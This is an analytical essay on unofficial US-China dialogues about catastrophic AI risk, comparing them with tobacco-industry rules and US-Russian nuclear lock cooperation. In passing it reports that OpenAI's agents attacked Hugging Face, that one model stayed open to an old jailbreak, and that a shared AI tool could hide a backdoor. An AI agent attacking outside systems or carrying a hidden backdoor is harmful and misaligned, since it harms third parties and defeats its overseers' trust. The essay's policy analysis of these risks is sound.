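Chinese and Western scientists began a series of meetings on catastrophic AI risks in October 2023, almost three years before the US and Chinese governments announced their official dialogue. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings "track II". The participants may be academics, company staff or former officials, but they speak only for themselves. They can discuss ideas their governments have not approved, though they can't commit anyone to carrying them out.

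Among participants, Chinese researchers tend to have closer ties to their government than American ones do. This may make them better informed about official thinking but less free to say what they think.

### What a convenor does

A convenor organises a dialogue and tries to make it useful. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a guide to convening meetings of mainly technical experts from the United States, China and perhaps elsewhere.

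Convenors first have to choose the participants. Guest and colleagues recommend people who can look beyond official positions and are well connected to the organisations the convenors hope to influence. Including experts from other countries could make the meeting feel less like a contest between the United States and China. But of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, all except those two and India are clear American allies, so a wider meeting could leave the Chinese participants feeling outnumbered.

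To help people speak freely, the convenor can adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The convenor can also keep some participants' names from the public. Both measures make it harder to hold people to what they said.

Translation can be difficult even when everyone speaks good English. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in Chinese AI regulation it has often meant keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. An American who hears a promise of "AI safety" may have something different in mind. Guest and colleagues suggest hiring translators who understand machine learning and having experts from both sides write a glossary together.

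During the meeting, the convenor may notice misunderstandings that the participants have missed. In one track II dialogue, each side thought its own politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each expected the other to act first. The facilitator ended the deadlock by pointing this out. The convenor can also give a difficult question to a small group with something in common. A few Indian and Pakistani submariners, for example, might make progress where their full delegations could not.

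The participants may then draft a public statement. If it shows that experts in both countries are worried, companies and officials will find it harder to reject precautions by arguing that the other side would never take them. But Guest and colleagues expect most influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations afterwards. The convenor should make clear how little power some participants have. Otherwise, trust may suffer when a company does the opposite of what its researcher recommended.

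### The evidence behind the advice

Guest and colleagues draw on a few past meetings, handbooks by experienced track II organisers, and their own judgement. They acknowledge that they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues.

Their advice to avoid partisan funding has a clear historical example in the Pugwash conferences. These meetings of scientists from both sides of the Cold War lost credibility in the United States because much of the money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics considered sympathetic to communism.

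The evidence on confidentiality is mixed. Pugwash's organisers thought it essential, but the main organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. The US National Institutes of Health adopted those recommendations. However, Asilomar is a weak guide to meetings between rivals, because only 12 of its 139 participants came from institutions in countries that were not American allies, and six of those 12 were from Switzerland.

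The advice on running discussions comes mainly from people who worked on violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. Much of the rest is Guest and colleagues' own reasoning. The advice may well be right, but they don't compare similar meetings run in different ways.

They also warn that a dialogue can do harm. Participants who hear how powerful AI could become may decide that their own side should build it faster, a reaction the three have seen. Participants may also lose influence at home for meeting an adversary. President Johnson's administration, for example, kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

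Guest and colleagues worry less about leaks of technical knowledge, because researchers who want to share a discovery can already publish it. They still suggest, as a precaution, that convenors consider leaving out people who work on the most capable models. That would protect secrets but exclude many of the people best placed to change how a dangerous developer works.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

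The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in 2023. Their founders are Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, together with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

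*International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as a signatory of the second and third statements. The third meeting, in Venice in 2024, also included governance specialists such as Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024)).

The statements have become more specific. In 2023 the scientists called for coordinated global action on research and governance. In Beijing the following year they proposed red lines that AI development should not cross, and in Venice they discussed how to enforce them. Their proposals in Venice included preparing for emergencies and researching ways to verify developers' claims.

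The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants warned that, on current trends, criminals and other non-state groups with few resources would acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They considered such delays especially important for open-weight models. To reduce biological risks, they recommended filtering dangerous knowledge out of these models' training data, though they did not expect this to be enough in the long run.

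Clear effects on developers are hard to find. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on schedule three months after the London meeting. It later filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data in a way that resembles the London proposal for biology, but there is no public sign that the dialogue prompted this.

The scientists' dialogues may have influenced Chinese policy. In April 2025, seven months after the Venice meeting, the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary called for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, much as the scientists had. But the party had already treated AI safety as a public safety issue, alongside pandemics, in July 2024. The scientists may have influenced the details, or the party may have applied its usual approach to emergencies.

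### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a list of research problems that scientists from rival countries consider urgent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, which came out of a two-day meeting in May. Singapore's government organised the meeting with help from Concordia AI, a Beijing group that convenes safety discussions, and the Future of Life Institute.

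The organisers involved both sides early. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee came from Chinese organisations, and one of the three lead writers worked for Concordia. The writers drafted the text from existing research, including an international report that Bengio chairs, and revised it several times in response to comments from the committee and the other participants. Revising a draft is easier than negotiating a text from nothing, although whoever writes the first draft strongly influences what people discuss.

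The organisers also kept to technical research rather than policy. They looked for areas of mutual interest where developers could work together without giving up much competitive advantage, and compared this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety. Their examples included risk-management standards, some verification methods and some risk evaluations. Rival companies might also agree on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to act, since a shared threshold wouldn't help any of them build a better model.

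For open-weight models, the contributors prioritized testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. They also wanted better ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and to check that nobody can easily put it back. Chinese developers could use this research without revealing anything about their own models.

But the contributors acknowledged that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies needed stronger incentives to use them. DeepSeek, for example, left V4 Pro open to an old jailbreak that other Chinese models resisted, so it could have prevented the problem without more research.

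### China's AI Safety and Development Association

Unofficial dialogues can also lead to more permanent institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment based on dozens of interviews, describes how this happened in China. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at a November 2023 summit that China attended, a small group of Chinese experts with international connections began to want a counterpart.

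Yao and Xue were both in the group, along with Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. For months, several Chinese organisations seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose between them.

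The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that this reflects what each audience wants to hear. They think the government supported the association mainly to take part in international discussions, although the association's leading members seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

The association gives foreigners a point of contact, but in mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. By comparison, Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. The association didn't test models itself, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was on the US Entity List, which could make American organisations wary of working with it.

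The member institutions may matter more than the association. Several of them test models, and one, the state-affiliated institute CAICT, works with an industry alliance that persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments. Only three Chinese companies had signed the international commitments from the Seoul summit by early 2025, so a domestic body evidently found it easier to get signatures. Signing didn't guarantee much, since DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no published safety framework in mid-2026.

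### Choosing topics that leak little

Selective information sharing requires a way to tell which topics are safe to discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, considers four risks of working together: it might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. The table assesses these risks for a shared definition of an AI incident and for joint testing of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

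| Risk | Defining an AI incident | Joint cyberattack tests |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous AI everywhere | Very low; experts write down what they already know | Low, but developers may train models to score well |
| Helping a rival catch up | Very low | High if testers share ways to get the most out of a model |
| Revealing other secrets | Low if the definition avoids technical detail | High if the tests imitate real infrastructure |
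| Opportunity to do harm | Low; a partner may push for wording that suits it | Higher; a partner may tamper with shared systems or models |

Testers' methods for getting better results from a model can be valuable. For example, testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. If testers shared a similar discovery about cyberattacks, a rival could use it immediately. Testers could reduce this risk by testing for something less sensitive, such as false or biased answers, or by sharing only the software that runs the tests.

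Bucknall and colleagues conclude that common protocols and research on verification are easier areas for cooperation than evaluations and shared infrastructure. But a partner who helps design a system for checking compliance could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to cheat. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find mistakes would make this harder.

The test measures only the risks of cooperation, so a topic can pass because it is unimportant. Defining an incident is important because the official US-China incident channel still has no published threshold for alerts. Unofficial experts could draft a definition and try it on real cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, before officials had to commit to one.

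### Whom the convenors reach

The known participants in IDAIS are mostly academics, many of whom were already worried about AI. They can influence governments, but few of them can change what a company trains or releases.

The Singapore meeting reached more developers. Its list of contributors includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. However, the companies that most needed persuading were largely absent. The list names nobody from Moonshot, or from xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, which were four of the five lowest-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's index two months later. It doesn't show whether the organisers invited them.

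A foreign convenor may therefore have to reach Chinese developers through other Chinese organisations. CAICT is a promising candidate, since it already tests some of their models and had two people on the Singapore list. American officials don't need a broker to reach xAI, because they can meet its owner directly.

UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, could do part of this work better than an academic convenor. It has tested Kimi K3 and could show Moonshot's engineers exactly what went wrong, whereas a professor can usually offer only general advice. It had approached Chinese organisations by mid-2025, according to Singer and colleagues, but little is publicly known about the outcome.

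But UK AISI is part of a US ally's government and published its Kimi K3 results jointly with a US agency, so Moonshot might reasonably expect anything it told the British testers to reach the US government. Government testers may also find it hard to promise confidentiality if a company admits to something dangerous. They are probably better at explaining a specific flaw than at hosting a frank discussion between rivals.

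Singapore has fairly good relations with the United States and China, and has already worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on deliberately provoking models into unsafe behaviour. Someone from UK AISI was also on the 2026 contributor list, so British and Chinese testers have at least worked on the same document. Singapore could ask them to agree on whom to contact at each developer and what the testers may publish. The testers could then privately tell a developer like Moonshot about a flaw before it releases a model.

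## Precedents from tobacco control and nuclear weapons

Governments have had to choose between contact and isolation before, and two of their policies are old enough that the results can be examined. Most of the world's countries have joined a treaty that calls on them to keep cigarette companies at a distance. The United States, by contrast, helped the Soviet Union and later Russia guard nuclear weapons aimed at American cities.

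### Why health officials avoid tobacco companies

In January 1954, the main American cigarette makers ran an advertisement in hundreds of newspapers promising to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate closely with public health authorities. For decades afterwards, they publicly disputed evidence that many of their own scientists accepted. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents, and in 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public.

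Technical cooperation with the industry also went badly. From the late 1960s, the US National Cancer Institute worked with company scientists for about a decade to develop a less hazardous cigarette. In 2001 the institute found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had greatly reduced disease. One reason was that smokers of low-tar brands inhaled more deeply.

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. In 2008, countries adopted WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. The guidelines open by reporting that experts who studied the industry's internal documents for WHO concluded that the industry had deliberately set out to subvert governments and WHO. *Firm foundation or neglected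 cornerstone* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) describes the convention as WHO's only treaty of this kind aimed at the risks from a particular industry.

Under the guidelines, officials should deal with tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse the industry's gifts, its help with drafting laws, and any partnership or voluntary agreement with it. They should also keep its employees off bodies that set health policy. The same rules apply to state-owned tobacco companies.

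The guidelines still allow plenty of information to reach the government. Under them, companies should have to report regularly on their production, marketing and lobbying, and face penalties for false statements. In effect, compulsory disclosure replaces private conversation. But countries have a lot of discretion, because the guidelines only encourage them to adopt these measures as far as their own laws allow.

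### How well countries follow Article 5.3

Most countries have adopted only a small part of the guidelines. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, compared 24 of the recommendations with records from 155 countries. Two thirds of the countries said they had taken some action, but overall they had carried out 16% of the recommendations. The true figure could be higher, because the study relied mainly on documents and only 15 countries answered the researchers' emails. It could also be lower, because the researchers gave full credit for partial measures.

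Much of the compliance came from general conflict-of-interest laws unrelated to the treaty. New measures usually covered only the health ministry, so companies could still lobby the finance ministry or parliament. Governments were especially likely to neglect the recommendations on monitoring the industry, so many limited contact with companies without getting the information that was supposed to replace it.

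This has happened even in Uganda, which has written Article 5.3 into law. In April 2025 its parliamentary finance committee invited British American Tobacco's local subsidiary to comment on tobacco taxes (Assunta 2025, *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*). The title of a study of Uganda, *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’*, sums up the attitude to Article 5.3 elsewhere in government. In Malaysia, a deputy health minister admitted that a ban on tobacco sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards was dropped from a 2023 law because of lobbying.

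In BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025), Assunta reports that industry interference had worsened in 46 of 90 countries since the previous index in 2023 and eased in 34. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd after a new government reversed the country's tobacco policies. Civil society groups produce the scores using only public information, so a secretive government could look better than it deserves.

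Evidence from India, where states began adopting their own versions of the rule in 2015, is more encouraging. For *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 258 officials and campaigners in 17 states and territories. In several, a letter from the authorities was enough to end a partnership with a tobacco company. Schools in Tamil Nadu, for example, stopped taking industry support for a spelling competition.

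Participants from two states said tobacco companies had stopped openly approaching senior health officials but had begun approaching junior ones, sometimes through front groups. One state allowed the companies to contact only two senior officials, which made the contact easier to watch. None of the states monitored interference systematically, so it may have become less visible without becoming less common.

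It is harder to show that keeping the industry away reduces smoking. In *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared 30 countries using an earlier edition of the index, which runs from 0 to 100. A score 10 points higher was associated with a daily smoking rate about 1.7 percentage points higher and a score 0.9 points lower on a scale of tobacco control measures that runs from 6 to 29.

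These are only correlations. A government that doesn't care much about smoking may both welcome the industry and pass weak laws. When Lee and colleagues looked at the parts of the index separately, unnecessary meetings with the industry had no clear relationship with the strength of tobacco control. A lack of formal protections against interference did have one, but with so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The study gives some support to Article 5.3 as a whole but little to the idea that cutting meetings would be enough.

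### Applying the tobacco rule to AI

Tobacco regulators could establish the main harm without the companies' help, because researchers could compare the health of smokers and non-smokers. The companies' internal documents mainly showed what the companies had known. AI evaluators can test a published model on their own, but they often depend on developers for other evidence. METR needed OpenAI's records to work out why the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

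The exception for strictly necessary contact would therefore have to be much wider for AI than for tobacco. Even so, some current arrangements would fail the test used for tobacco.

| Tobacco guideline | Comparable dealings with AI developers |
|---|---|
| Meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it | Government tests of unreleased models would probably qualify |
| Hold dealings in public where possible | Australia questioned OpenAI at a parliamentary hearing; US officials met the White House Accord's signatories privately |
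| Refuse voluntary agreements | The White House Accord is voluntary |
| Refuse industry codes offered in place of law | The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write its own standards without government oversight |
| Require information and penalise false answers | The European Commission can do this for general-purpose models |

The guidelines are also premised on a "fundamental and irreconcilable" conflict between the industry and public health. That is fair for tobacco, which kills people who use it as intended. An AI company has more room to compromise, since it can stop its model from writing malware and still sell the model. The conflict looks more like tobacco's when a government considers banning the development of more powerful models, because any such ban would harm the company's main business.

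A coalition could reasonably exclude developers from drafting laws but still send evaluators to their offices. Compulsory disclosure could replace some of the friendlier contact, but probably not all, because a regulator has to know what to ask for. METR discovered important gaps in OpenAI's first batch of transcripts only by working through them and talking to staff. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also become too polite toward it, which is a reason to give them a legal right of access.

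The tobacco industry's habit of seeking out friendlier ministries could be an even bigger problem with AI. Many defence and education ministries want good AI models, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers that most lack with tobacco companies. A rule that applied only to the safety regulator would still let developers talk to many other officials.

### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

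A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In the early 1960s, the United States kept many nuclear weapons at bases in Europe, where a thief, a rogue officer or an allied government might have tried to use one without the president's permission. President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962.

Early versions were fairly simple combination locks. Later ones disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes, and engineers built them so deep into the warhead that an intruder would have to dismantle it to bypass them. The locks prevent unauthorised use, but not a reckless decision by a leader who has the codes.

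The United States had a selfish reason to want similar locks on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the American precautions in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to take its own. The basic idea was useful without blueprints because Soviet engineers were capable of designing a lock themselves.

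Giving a rival a more advanced lock is riskier. The details might help the rival defeat American locks or learn how American warheads work. A country that trusts its locks might also keep more weapons ready for use. RAND reports that American policymakers feared this would happen in Pakistan and increase the overall danger.

The United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001, but it did not share the locks. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that American officials thought the law prohibited sharing them, and that Pakistani officials suspected an American device might contain a hidden switch for turning their weapons off.

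### Cooperation between weapons laboratories

Russian and American weapons scientists went much further in the 1990s. They had already met during the Cold War. In 1988, each side measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, to try out methods for verifying a treaty. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the countries' main weapons laboratories visited each other.

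Russia had enormous stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium and was struggling to pay the people who looked after them. The Soviet system had relied more on guards, closed cities and close surveillance of employees than on exact inventories. That became dangerous once the state weakened and workers had a reason to steal. From 1994, American and Russian specialists installed seals, cameras and computerised inventory systems, and put radiation detectors at exits. They also held exchanges on handling and transporting warheads safely.

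During the visits, American scientists saw weaknesses that satellites could not have revealed, and each successful project made it easier to get into more sensitive places. But in 1999 the US General Accounting Office found that a related programme, meant to provide civilian work for former weapons scientists, had paid some who were still working on Russian weapons.

Despite the good relations between the scientists, Russia ended most of the cooperation in late 2014, after annexing Crimea. The improvements to its sites remained, but the United States lost much of its ability to see whether Russia was maintaining them.

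### Ding on simple and complex technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why some of these efforts succeeded. He compared American help to the Soviet Union and Russia with the much more limited cooperation with China and Pakistan. His explanation is based on the complexity of the technology. A speech or brief conversation can be enough to share a simple design, but sharing a complex one requires close and lasting contact between specialists.

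Written instructions leave out much of what experts know. Engineers fitting an advanced lock to a foreign warhead would need to understand how the warhead works, which its owner will be reluctant to explain. Specialists who have worked together for years can find out what help is needed without demanding every secret, and can vouch for each other to their own governments.

American and Russian laboratories had time to build such relationships. Exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s but collapsed within a few years amid accusations of Chinese spying. RAND likewise concludes that a lack of earlier engagement hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

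Ding's explanation is plausible, but there are too few cases to distinguish it from a political one. Russia asked for help when its relations with the United States were unusually good. Legal restrictions and fear of a hidden switch might have prevented a transfer to Pakistan even if the scientists had known each other well. Governments may also permit lasting contact mainly with countries they already want to help.

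### Safety methods that also improve models

Some AI safety knowledge is as easy to share as the idea of a coded lock. One developer could warn another that a particular jailbreak works, or advise it to remove impossible tasks from its agents' tests, as METR's findings suggest. The recipient would need only a page of text to act on either. The new US-China incident channel could presumably carry such warnings.

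Training a model to resist jailbreaks in general, or monitoring thousands of agents at once, is more complicated. Engineers would have to compare failed attempts, examine training data and adapt each method to a different model. If Ding is right, that would take years of contact between specialists, for which occasional meetings between finance officials are a poor substitute.

But those specialists would also be learning how to build better models. Many AI safety methods can make a model more capable, whereas a permissive action link doesn't increase a bomb's explosive power. So the most demanding safety methods require the kind of contact in which a developer is most likely to reveal something valuable.

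Much of the cooperation between the weapons laboratories concerned guarding nuclear material, which both sides could discuss without revealing how to design better bombs. The nearest equivalent in AI may be protecting model weights from theft. Better server security would help keep a dangerous model away from criminals and do little to make it more capable.

This would do little for Moonshot or DeepSeek, because they publish their weights. Help for them would have to come before release, for example with filtering the training data.

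A Chinese developer might also distrust an American safety tool for the same reason Pakistan distrusted American locks. Publishing the code would help if the tool were ordinary software. But if it were an AI model, inspection might not show whether it had a backdoor. Outside researchers could run Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next themselves, but they still couldn't rule out a deliberate backdoor in it.

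Finally, the weapons laboratories worked for their governments, so an agreement between the two states could cover both the scientists and the secrets. OpenAI and Moonshot are private companies competing for customers. Government-backed testers such as CAISI in the United States and CAICT in China would be more natural partners, since neither sells models. But these testers mostly study models built by others, whereas the weapons scientists had designed the warheads they were trying to make safer.
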